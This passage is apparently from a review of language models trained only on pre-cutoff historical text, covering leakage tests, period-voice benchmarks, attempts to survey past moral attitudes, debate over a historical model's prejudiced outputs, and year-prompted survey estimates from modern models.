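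### Answers made from the words of one passage

A program can check the rule that Luo and colleagues set for TypewriterLM's answers. For a source passage $p$, let $V(p)$ be the set of words in it and $A$ the short list of permitted function words. An answer $y$ is acceptable only if

$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

The program checks that the words and numbers in an answer also appear in the passage. If a passage from 1880 says that "a prudent wife keeps the household accounts", the answer "The wife keeps the accounts" passes. "The wife manages the budget" fails because "manages" and "budget" aren't in the passage, even though both words existed in 1880. The program allows a few repairs, such as rejoining a word that the scanner split at the end of a line.

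Luo and colleagues first made 1,000 question-and-answer pairs this way and added 30 longer dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864. They then tuned TypewriterLM to write a question for a given answer. This produced 287,860 more pairs without using a modern model to write the questions.

The rule controls vocabulary better than opinion. "A wife may keep her own accounts" and "A wife may not keep her own accounts" both use only old words, but they express opposite opinions. Modern models also ranked the first set of answers for quality and filtered the second for coherence. If they favoured passages that a present-day reader finds reasonable, the tuned model would lean the same way even if it used no modern words.

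TypewriterLM's stricter tuning didn't make it much worse at conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared TypewriterLM's answers with those of GPT-1900, which was tuned on answers that a modern model had written freely, and chose TypewriterLM's in 46.5% of cases.

Researchers can avoid post-training by having the text predictor finish a sentence or by measuring the probability it gives to a sentence they supply.

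### Surprise at later events

One test of a cutoff uses these probabilities. A model that has read nothing after 1913 should find a description of the Russian Revolution less probable than a description of the French one. The usual measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{text})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the training penalties for predicting each token in the text. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits, and dividing by the length in bytes lets researchers compare short texts with long ones. In English, a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. Using bytes instead of tokens matters because models split text into tokens differently.

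Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They asked the model what it thought about each event, but scored only the event's description and year in the prompt. TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. Over a 50-byte description, the difference is about 18 bits, which makes the later description roughly 360,000 times less probable.

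| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900, before post-training | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM, before post-training | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie, before post-training | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Each model's ratio compares events before and after its own cutoff. Llama, the modern model, has the highest ratio at 1.42, but this compares events before and after 2023, with only 38 in the later group, so it is not evidence about 1913. The curves over time are more useful. Llama's surprise stays roughly flat through the early twentieth century, while that of the pre-cutoff models begins to rise around their cutoffs. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to later events simply being harder to describe.

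Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise was higher for events after 1930, rising especially for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Kocur tested single words by placing old and new vocabulary in matching sentences. For the largest Polish model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words from after 1918 than for older words. Two modern Polish models didn't show this gap.

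These results show that the models were trained on much less text about the years after their cutoffs, but not that they were trained on none. Talkie has a higher ratio than TypewriterLM even though it can name Roosevelt's laws. Luo and colleagues also tested the standard GPT-1900 base model, which was trained on some post-1900 data according to another model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The base model's ratio was still 1.40.

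Post-training also changes the probabilities. After TypewriterLM was tuned on the small set of 1,030 examples, its surprise rose to 1.958 for earlier events and 2.540 for later ones. The ratio of later to earlier stayed at 1.30, but the model assigned much lower probabilities to text of any date. A value probe based on probabilities could therefore give different results before and after tuning, even when the tuning used only old words.

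### What the surprise test responds to

Liu ran the most informative check of the method. The test text was a history of China's Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, which recounts events year by year and wasn't in the training corpus. Liu divided the model's surprise by that of a modern reference model and compared the result for two periods:

$$\frac{h_M(\text{after 1840})\,/\,h_R(\text{after 1840})}{h_M(\text{up to 1820})\,/\,h_R(\text{up to 1820})}$$

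$M$ is the model under test, $R$ is the reference model, and $h$ is the average number of bits per character. For Lüshi-1840, the two fractions were 1.326 and 0.958, which gives a ratio of 1.38. For four modern models, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01.

Liu then trained two smaller models that differed only in their training text. One used the corpus up to 1840, and the other also used later court records and books. These additions increased the amount of text by 2.7% and lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' surprisal for events was almost equal in every decade up to the 1810s and began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start.

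So the test results depend on which years the training sources cover, not on the model's stated cutoff. The court chronicles in the original corpus end in 1820, and the model's surprise begins to rise around then, two decades before that cutoff. A historian who used Lüshi-1840 to study attitudes in the 1830s would be relying on a model trained on little text about that period.

Small amounts of contamination are much harder to detect. Liu searched the cleaned corpus for names and dates that the cleaning program hadn't used and found at least four whole books that were probably from after the cutoff date, along with the medical editor's notes and other scattered additions. None of the tests on the model revealed them. This kind of search is a good precaution for any corpus, because checking only for the terms the program was set to delete can't detect later text that doesn't contain them.

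### Asking about later events

Luo and colleagues also asked each model directly about 1,744 events from the same list. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

| Model after post-training | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
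|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

TypewriterLM's poor recall of earlier events makes its leakage figures less reassuring. It answered strictly correctly about only one of 1,168 events after its cutoff, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, but it also failed on nearly 94% of earlier events, many of which its corpus must mention. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, one success suggests that the training text covers about 16 of the later events. The true number could be higher, because leaked events probably appear less often and are harder to recall.

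Neither test checks for later values. Luo and colleagues mention "post-1913 social values" as a kind of leakage that their tests could miss. A preface from 1960 may discuss marriage without naming a datable event, and it would influence the model's answer to a question about working wives without changing its knowledge of history. Researchers could remove the suspect volumes, retrain the model and see whether its attitudes change, but they would have to pay for the whole training run twice.

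### How well the models represent their period

Standard tests of language models put models trained only on old text at a disadvantage because the questions are modern. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite everyday questions from one such test in the style and setting of an earlier century, with changes such as "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". The accuracy of TypewriterLM, a pre-cutoff model, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A pre-cutoff model might similarly misinterpret a moral question in present-day English, and its answer would then reflect the misunderstanding as much as the values it learned from its training text.

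Talkie also does worse than its web-trained twin on standard tests overall, though it does about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halves the gap in knowledge.

Chronologic, the benchmark by Underwood and colleagues, takes its correct answers from the period itself. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask for a missing phrase or sentence (cloze questions), some test knowledge or reasoning, and others ask for a short passage in a particular voice. Most specify whose voice, because people of the same period disagreed. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have seen it in 1922. The correct answer credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay's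 involvement. One wrong answer, taken from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

The benchmark has two scoring methods. The first measures likelihood. The model doesn't write anything, and researchers calculate the average log-probability it gives to each token of a supplied answer:

$$\ell(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the answer. If the genuine answer scores −2.1 and every wrong one scores −2.4 or lower, the model gets the question right.

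In the second method the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the questions, Claude compares it with the genuine one without knowing which is which, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. The other 346 have no clear line between right and wrong, so Claude compares the model's answer with several genuine and wrong ones, two at a time. A formula from the ranking of competitors turns the results into strengths:

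$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b)}}$$

An answer with a strength $\theta$ of 2 should beat one with a strength of 1 about 73% of the time. Underwood and colleagues scale the strengths so that a typical genuine answer scores 90 out of 100. Six human readers agreed with the resulting order in 68.9% of comparisons and with each other in 66.7%. The scoring is therefore about as reliable as a human reader, though human readers are not very reliable on this task.

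| Scoring | Model | Cloze | Writing in a given voice | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Talkie, before post-training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood | Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Likelihood | Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Likelihood | Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Free writing | Talkie, after post-training | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
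| Free writing | GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Free writing | GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie leads on likelihood because it learned to predict old prose. Modern models can score worse than random guessing, since they may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a genuine one in the English of 1870. Talkie's twin has the same design and had the same amount of training computation, but it scored only 18.2 on cloze questions against Talkie's 39.5, which is good evidence that the training text causes the gap. Part of that gap, and perhaps most of it, is due to style. Tuning Qwen on period text closed most of its gap to Talkie on cloze questions, but much less of the gap on writing in a given voice.

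Free writing requires a model to understand a complicated instruction, work out what would fit and then express it. Talkie's post-training leaves it poor at understanding such instructions. When scored by likelihood, the tuned Talkie picked the right cloze answer 37.4% of the time, but it wrote an acceptable one only 6.3% of the time. Even so, it beat GPT-4o at writing in a given voice. GPT-6 Astra can reason at length before it answers and can draw on what later historians have written. Its success shows that it can produce a plausible passage, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities match those of the period.

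Talkie is also less precise about dates than its training might suggest. When a question specified a year, a separate dating model dated Talkie's prose about 13 years too late on average, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra. Underwood and colleagues point out that training a model on text from before 1930 doesn't guarantee that it will learn the differences within that text. Talkie's corpus probably also contains more text from the later decades, which would make its prose resemble later writing.

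They suggest using likelihood to study changing manners. A researcher would take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how its probability under a model changes with the stated year, country or type of book. This would probe the model's values without post-training or a modern judge. But none of the models they tested did well enough on cloze questions for the experiment to be reliable. Talkie, the best of them, still chose the wrong answer about 60% of the time.

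## Putting moral questions to models trained on old text

Pollsters need living respondents, so polls on working wives go back only to 1936. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (2024), Varnum, Baumard and colleagues proposed getting around this limit by training a language model on the writings of a past society and then giving it the surveys and experiments that psychologists give to people today.

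### The proposal to survey the dead

Michael Varnum, a social psychologist, explains the motive in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* People who study cultural change usually have to infer attitudes from indirect evidence such as divorce records, crime figures and the wording of books, but they could ask a model new questions. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes some of the paper's examples, including a comparison of how Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games. The respondents would be "faux individuals" whose answers could, in principle, reflect the psychology of their society.

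Studies of living populations had made this seem feasible. Varnum mentions one in which ChatGPT simulated the participants in 70 survey experiments, with results that correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used a model trained on text up to 2019 to simulate American liberals and conservatives answering questions about COVID-19, and the model reproduced partisan differences that surveys later found. These researchers could compare the simulated answers with real ones, but nobody has such answers for 1850, so success with living people is only weak evidence that the method works for earlier populations.

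Varnum and his co-authors acknowledge that surviving texts come mostly from elites. One remedy he suggests is to weight the model's answers by social class. In its simplest form, this would be

$$\hat{a} = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the share of approving answers when the model speaks as a member of class $k$, and $w_k$ is that class's share of the population. Suppose a model approves of working wives 10% of the time as a gentleman and 40% of the time as a labourer. If labourers made up 80% of the population, the weighted figure is 34%. (These numbers are invented.) The weakness is in the 40%. If the model learned about labourers mainly from what gentlemen wrote about them, weighting gives more influence to a gentleman's idea of a labourer.

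Varnum also suggests checking the answers against other historical records, and expects the work to start with the past 100 or 150 years, where it should be easier. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* is more sceptical and argues that such models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations.

### Turning poll questions into unfinished sentences

Yakura and colleagues made the most developed attempt so far, giving Talkie twelve moral questions and comparing its answers with those of a modern model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Theirs appears to be the only published moral questionnaire for a pre-cutoff model.

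They started with about 420 survey wordings, taken from old Gallup questions and a collection of repeated survey items that the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert had assembled. The General Social Survey was too large to read through, so they ranked its items by how far public opinion had moved since each was first asked. They then took the item with the largest shift in each subject category, which added 44 candidates.

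They then dropped questions that a pre-1930 model couldn't understand and questions that didn't ask for a moral evaluation. For example, they excluded a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, since a change in the answers would reflect medical research. Forty-one candidates survived, and the researchers chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The twelve items cover:

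- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- premarital relations, same-sex relations and interracial marriage
- capital punishment and the physical discipline of children
- police permits for buying guns
- the employment of an openly homosexual teacher

This list is bound to make 1930 and the present look very different. The ranking of General Social Survey items favoured subjects on which opinion has changed, and the list has no item on theft or lying, on which people in the two periods might well agree. Yakura and colleagues describe the set as a sample of contested moral positions.

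Next they turned each question into a sentence for the model to finish. In 1936 Gallup asked, "Do you approve of a married woman earning money in business or industry ..." The new version is "A married woman taking a paying job when her husband can already support the ...", which the model completes with a verdict and then a reason. The new version leaves out "approve", so any moral language has to come from the model.

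Some of the rewriting also changed the meaning of the question. Gallup asked in 1936 about "the birth control movement". Present-day participants might not recognise that phrase, so the new sentence is about married couples limiting the number of their children. Someone in 1936 could have approved of the practice and still disliked the campaigners.

Wording also affected Talkie's answers. It treated "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a sentence about childbirth, so the researchers added "deliberately". When a sentence began with the amount a government spends on poor relief, Talkie completed it with a word like "large". The researchers caught these misreadings because the answers made no sense as moral verdicts. A misreading that produced a sensible verdict would be much harder to notice.

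### How the researchers collected the answers

When Talkie had to continue a sentence with "because", it tended to repeat its verdict as the reason. The researchers therefore used two prompts, the first asking for a one-word judgement. The second included that word and asked for a reason of at most twelve words, continuing from "The reason is that".

They ran each item 25 times with random sampling, in which the model picks each token according to its probabilities, and once with the most probable token at every step. From these answers they chose one reference answer per item. It had to be coherent, and its reason couldn't be empty or circular. Beyond that, they preferred answers that took the side the model had taken most often and gave a reason that a present-day participant could understand and perhaps guess. They didn't edit any of the text.

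It isn't entirely clear which version of Talkie produced these answers. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, but another describes the system participants used as instruction-tuned. The tuned version is more likely to have picked up modern attitudes, because Claude judged its answers during post-training.

### Talkie's verdicts and the old polls

Yakura and colleagues print three of Talkie's twelve reference answers:

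| Subject | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty for murder | Justifiable | "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished" |
| Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves | Justifiable | "it prevents him from doing worse" |
| Marriage between a man and woman of different races | Unsuccessful | "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" |

The last verdict is as much a prediction as a moral judgement. An author could expect such marriages to fail because of other people's hostility without thinking them wrong, although Talkie's reason suggests disapproval of the marriages themselves.

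Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items. The paper doesn't list the verdicts by item, so it doesn't show which two they agreed on. In 94 of 300 initial attempts (31%), GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a side, so the researchers required it, but not Talkie, to choose one of two sides. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore involve positions that GPT-5.5 wouldn't have taken without this requirement.

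The researchers also compared Talkie with the earliest available poll result for each of the eight Gallup items. Talkie's majority verdict matched the public's on five. The 1962 abortion poll asked about a specific case, and excluding it leaves five matches out of seven. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time and at least five of seven 23% of the time, so this is very little evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion.

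It isn't much evidence against Talkie either. Gallup first asked these questions between 1936 and 1969, and Talkie's corpus ends in 1930. On a subject where opinion moved quickly, a model that reflects its period accurately should give different answers from a 1960s poll. Comparing only which answer the majority gave also discards most of what a poll measures. In 1936, 18% of Americans approved of wives working. A model that approved 5% of the time and one that approved 45% of the time would both count as agreeing with that poll.

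### What one answer per item hides

A single reference answer doesn't show how consistent the model's answers are. Suppose all 25 of Talkie's sampled answers condemn one practice, but only 14 of 25 condemn another. Both practices would get a disapproving reference answer, although the answers about the second are almost evenly split. The underlying rate of condemnation for the second could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%, so we couldn't be sure that most answers would condemn it.

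This happened to some extent with two of the real items. Yakura and colleagues report that Talkie gave answers on both sides of the questions about euthanasia and the physical discipline of children. One participant, asked to predict Talkie's answer about spanking, wrote that it was "not a good practice". The reference answer was "justifiable", and the scoring rules gave the opposite verdict one point out of five, even though some of Talkie's own answers had agreed with the participant.

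A fixed reference answer makes sense in an experiment on people, because everyone in a group should be scored against the same answer. But when the aim is to measure a model's values, the variation in its answers is part of the result. Talkie's reasons varied even more than its verdicts and almost never repeated, so the reference answer includes only one of the many reasons it gave.

Talkie's attitudes also seem to depend on how general the question is. In free conversation, participants often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently. A questionnaire only about equality would make Talkie look much more liberal than one about interracial marriage.

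### Which period the answers come from

Even a consistent answer from Talkie may not reflect 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested Talkie before its release asked 100 copies of it what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When asked who was president, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover, but another answer was James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him. When the historian asked 70 copies about themselves, the answers overwhelmingly described men, and a surprising number described someone living in London. The professions included physician, journalist and gentleman.

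The comparison with Gallup is therefore even less direct than the dates suggest, because it may be between something like the opinions of educated Londoners in 1860 and those of the American public in the mid-twentieth century.

A model's guess at the year may not match the date of the texts that shaped its moral attitudes, though. Res Obscura attributes part of the Victorian manner to post-training on etiquette manuals, including one from 1859, and suggests that training on Old Bailey records instead would produce a very different voice. Researchers could test whether the choice of texts also affects moral attitudes by post-training the same base model on each set and giving both versions the twelve sentences. If the verdicts differed, they would depend partly on which old texts developers used to teach the model to converse.

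Göttlich and colleagues, who developed Ranke-4B, make a stronger claim for their models. They write that models with a strict cutoff "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments", but their article gives no measurements of this. In their project description, they invite readers to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913 about subjects such as gender roles and empire. One of their examples is a question about the gravest dangers to peace, to which the 1913 model responds with tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Germany and Austria. Newspapers of the time would have supplied that answer, and it reveals little about the model's moral attitudes.

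Ranke-4B could allow a better test, because its 1939 and 1946 versions have cutoffs after Gallup began polling. Researchers could compare the 1939 version's answers about working wives with a poll taken three years before its cutoff. They would first have to remove newspaper reports of the poll from the training text, since the model might otherwise have learned the result from them.

### The experiment on present-day readers

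Yakura and colleagues built their questionnaire for an experiment on people, which produced the study's firmest results. It tested whether contact with Talkie would weaken the belief that people used to be more moral. Mastroianni and Gilbert call this belief an illusion because people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed about the same across years of surveys.

The researchers randomly assigned 240 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two models, 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". They then learned which kind of model they had and asked it a few questions. In the main task they predicted its verdicts and reasons on four of the twelve items, with up to three attempts at each and feedback after every attempt.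 They then talked with the model again and repeated the ratings.

The outcome was the change in the gap between the present and the past:

$$\Delta D = (r_{\text{today}} - r_{\text{past}})_{\text{after}} - (r_{\text{today}} - r_{\text{past}})_{\text{before}}$$

Here $r$ is a participant's rating. A participant who first rates people today at 5 and people 100 years ago at 6 has a gap of −1, which means she sees a decline. If she later lowers her rating of the past to 4, the gap becomes +1 and her change is 2 points.

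| Average | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| Rating of people 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Gap between today and 100 years ago, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Gap between today and 100 years ago, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| Change in the gap | 0.87 | 0.08 |

The two changes differ by 0.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.15. This is a moderate effect (d = 0.56, a little over half a standard deviation). Participants who used Talkie hardly changed their view of people today, so nearly all of the effect came from a lower opinion of the past. The share of them who thought people valued morality less today than 100 years ago fell from 61% before the session to 41% afterwards. In the other group, it fell from 54% to 50%.

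These figures measure what readers in 2026 believe about the past and don't show whether Talkie's picture of 1930 was accurate. A model that exaggerated the period's prejudices might well have lowered people's opinion of that era further. The surveys behind the idea of an illusion don't go back a hundred years, so they can't show whether the participants' first or second ratings of people in the 1920s were closer to the truth.

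It is also unclear why the participants changed their minds. They had rated kindness and honesty, but the questions they answered were mostly about sex, race, punishment and the role of women, and they often asked Talkie about similar subjects. Yakura and colleagues accept that this may have caused part of the change. A participant who learns that an old text condemns interracial marriage may reasonably think worse of its author, but she hasn't learned whether people of the time were honest with their neighbours.

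Participants who had used Talkie also lowered their rating of people 20 years ago, from 5.62 to 5.24, although its corpus contains nothing about them. The researchers suggest that participants adjusted this rating to fit their new view of the more distant past. Knowing that the model was historical may itself have affected the ratings, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 can't rule this out. Participants gave their second ratings within minutes of the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

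There was little sign that Talkie made participants reconsider their own values. The two groups' answers to that question differed by only 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. One participant wrote that the exercise "showed me morality is relative to the time you live in".

### The dispute over offensive answers

Yakura and colleagues' participants had to pass a check that they understood what their model was trained on, and received an explanation at the end. Visitors to Talkie's public website get much less preparation. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) describe asking Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It answered that it would not, because the association would be "injurious" to the child, and added that "Black and white should be kept separate". In another answer, it described women as intellectually inferior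 to men.

Polay and colleagues, doctoral students in history and computer science, argue that Talkie's corpus consists of whatever text was easy to obtain, so wealthy white men dominate it. They also object that the website introduces Talkie as a language model "from 1930", which encourages users to mistake the views of a narrow group for those of a whole period. When Farr met two of the developers five months before the release, she asked how they would choose texts and acknowledge gaps, and found only vague interest.

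Polay and colleagues report that the developers didn't train Talkie to avoid such answers because they didn't want to put a "thumb on the scale". This is a good reason for anyone measuring values, since a model trained to avoid racist answers would reveal little about the attitudes in the old texts. Historians studying the racism of the period would lose the evidence they need.

Polay and colleagues reply that the developers had already favoured some views when they chose the corpus. That is true, but retraining the model to be polite wouldn't correct this. The model would still draw on the same narrow set of authors, and its output would only show less of what they thought. More varied text would help more. Levine and colleagues explain that they used mainly English because they are native speakers and needed to check the sources closely. They plan to add other languages, partly to include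 more diverse perspectives. The benefit is limited because much was never printed and, as Polay and colleagues note, most digitised handwriting has no transcription.

The developers' position also has a weakness. They had already used etiquette manuals and a modern judge to shape Talkie's manner, so its answers in conversation don't reflect the corpus alone.

Polay and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they say the belief in women's inferiority was held largely by the white elite. No poll from 1930 can confirm this, and the low approval of working wives in Gallup's 1936 poll suggests at least some restrictive views of women were widespread.

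After the release, the developers added a separate program that checks messages to and from Talkie. It hides flagged answers behind a notice that they are "potentially inappropriate", with a button to show them. The program doesn't change the model's parameters, so researchers can still study its unfiltered answers. Polay and colleagues would prefer a notice explaining that the answer is probably incomplete and reflects a narrow perspective, which would be more useful to a visitor and take almost no effort to add. The Ranke-4B team plans what daily.dev calls a "responsible access framework" for sensitive material.

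As a measure of values, the screenshots have the same limitation as a single reference answer. They show that Talkie can produce racist and sexist statements, but not how often it does so or whether its answer would change if the question were worded differently. Researchers could find out by asking about the professor a few hundred times, in several phrasings, and by asking Talkie's web-trained twin the same question.

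## Asking present-day models to answer for an earlier year

Year prompting, in which a present-day model answers as people of an earlier year would have, is much easier to check than a pre-cutoff model, because researchers can choose years with good survey data. Two international programmes are especially useful for this because they repeat the same questions in the same countries. The World Values Survey has completed seven waves. The International Social Survey Programme covers one topic a year, such as religion or the family, and returns to each topic about once a decade.

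Asking about more than one year matters because a good answer for a single year proves little. Suppose 40% of a country approved of something in 2000 and 60% did in 2020. A model that answers 50% for both years is off by only 10 points each time, but it misses the 20-point rise entirely.

### Asking for percentages

In a typical prompt, the researcher gives the model the country, year, question and numbered answer options, and tells it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. The model then states a distribution, which many papers call "verbalized". In one older method, the model answers many times as an individual and the researcher counts the answers. In another, the researcher reads off the probability the model assigns to each option's number or letter.

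Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, illustrated the problem with those probabilities using a biased coin. They told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and had it simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones. The model came much closer when it wrote out the probabilities or produced a sequence of 30 flips.

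Meister and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the model's distribution of opinions to match the real one. GPT-4's error was 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 answers in a row, and 0.55 when the researchers used its token probabilities. The token probabilities were less accurate than assigning an equal share to every option, which gave an error of 0.36.

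Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using a language model to estimate how a group would answer a survey question. They took 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 pairs of question and group, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a member of the group and also stated a distribution of answers for the whole group. The stated distribution was closer to the survey results than the repeated individual answers were in 1,299 pairs (77%).

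Repeated answers did badly mainly because they hardly varied. If 60% of a group holds some view and the model picks the likeliest answer every time, the group will look unanimous. In many cases all 20 answers were identical. Repeated answers were therefore the better method for some groups whose members did nearly all agree. The test covers one small model and one American survey, but the other method's overall advantage is large and agrees with what Meister and colleagues found for other models.

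A stated distribution records the model's estimate of what other people think rather than its own view. This makes it a different kind of probe from the sentence completions that Yakura and colleagues collected from Talkie.

### Measuring a shift in opinion

Comparing two distributions takes some care. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a World Values Survey question to people in Bangladesh about whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country.

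| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | 1996, running total | 2018, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | | | |

The share who thought army rule was good rose from 7% to 39%, but a test that checked only the most common answer would find no change, because that answer was "very bad" in both years.

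The normalised Wasserstein distance picks this up. For a question with $K$ ordered and evenly spaced options, it is

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\right|$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the share of answers at option $j$ or below in distribution $p$, which is the running total in the table. The three gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points. Dividing by three gives 25.2 points, or a distance of about 0.25.

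Turning the 1996 answers into the 2018 answers would mean moving people along the scale by an average of about three quarters of a step, out of a possible three. A distance of 1 would mean that everyone had moved from one end of the scale to the other. The measure that Meister and colleagues used ignores the order of the options, so it treats a move from "very bad" to "fairly bad" the same as a move from "very bad" to "very good".

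The most common answer can also change when opinion barely does. Americans' most common rating of the conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs went from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, but the distance between the two years' answers was only 0.024. In ChronoCulture, the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs of surveys that showed a real shift in opinion.

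### How much change the models report

ChronoCulture consists of 10,360 pairs of surveys with the same question in the same country, one from an earlier year and one from a later year. The pairs cover 408 questions, 72 countries and the years 1985 to 2022. Saha and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen. Each model gave a distribution of answers for the earlier year, another for the later year, and a third with no year in the prompt.

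For each model they kept the 75% of question-and-country combinations on which its undated answer came closest to at least one survey. They wanted to avoid blaming a model's sense of time for errors that came from knowing little about the country. They then compared how far the model's answers moved with how far opinion moved:

$$r = \frac{W(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}})}{W(G_{\text{old}}, G_{\text{new}})}$$

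$P$ is the model's distribution and $G$ is the survey's. If a model's two answers for Bangladesh differed by 0.10, $r$ would be 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.4.

| Real change in opinion | Pairs in the benchmark | Both answers within 0.10 of the survey | Identical answers for both years | Median $r$ when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 2,607 | 54–80% | | |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 44–66% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 |
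| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 23–37% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 |
| 0.20 or more | 390 | 10–20% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 |

Each range runs from the lowest value for any model to the highest. Even for the largest changes, every model gave exactly the same distribution for both years at least a tenth of the time. When a model's answers did differ, the typical difference was well under half the real change.

The fall in $r$ down the table doesn't necessarily mean that the models get steadily worse as the real change grows. The real change is the denominator of $r$, so $r$ would fall even if the models' changes were unrelated to the real ones. When Saha and colleagues included identical answers, Llama's median was about 0.3 in all three rows. The safer conclusion is that the models understate large changes.

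The models reproduced the direction of opinion changes better than their size. Saha and colleagues scored direction with a cosine, where 1 means that the model's answers moved in the same direction as the survey's and 0 means that the two movements were unrelated. The median was between 0.84 and 0.92 for the largest changes, but at most 0.50 for changes under 0.10. In 30–36% of the pairs with a stable opinion, the models' two answers still differed by more than 0.03.

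Saha and colleagues also checked which year's survey each answer resembled. Where opinion had shifted, both of a model's answers were closer to the same year's survey in 80–87% of pairs. Each answer was closer to the survey from the year the model was asked to answer for in only 9–15% of pairs.

This figure mixes two kinds of error. Suppose approval rose from 30% to 40%, and a model answers 45% for the earlier year and 55% for the later one. Both answers are 15 points too high and closer to the later survey, even though the model has the size and direction of the change exactly right. The low values of $r$ are better evidence that the models underestimate change, because a constant error doesn't affect them.

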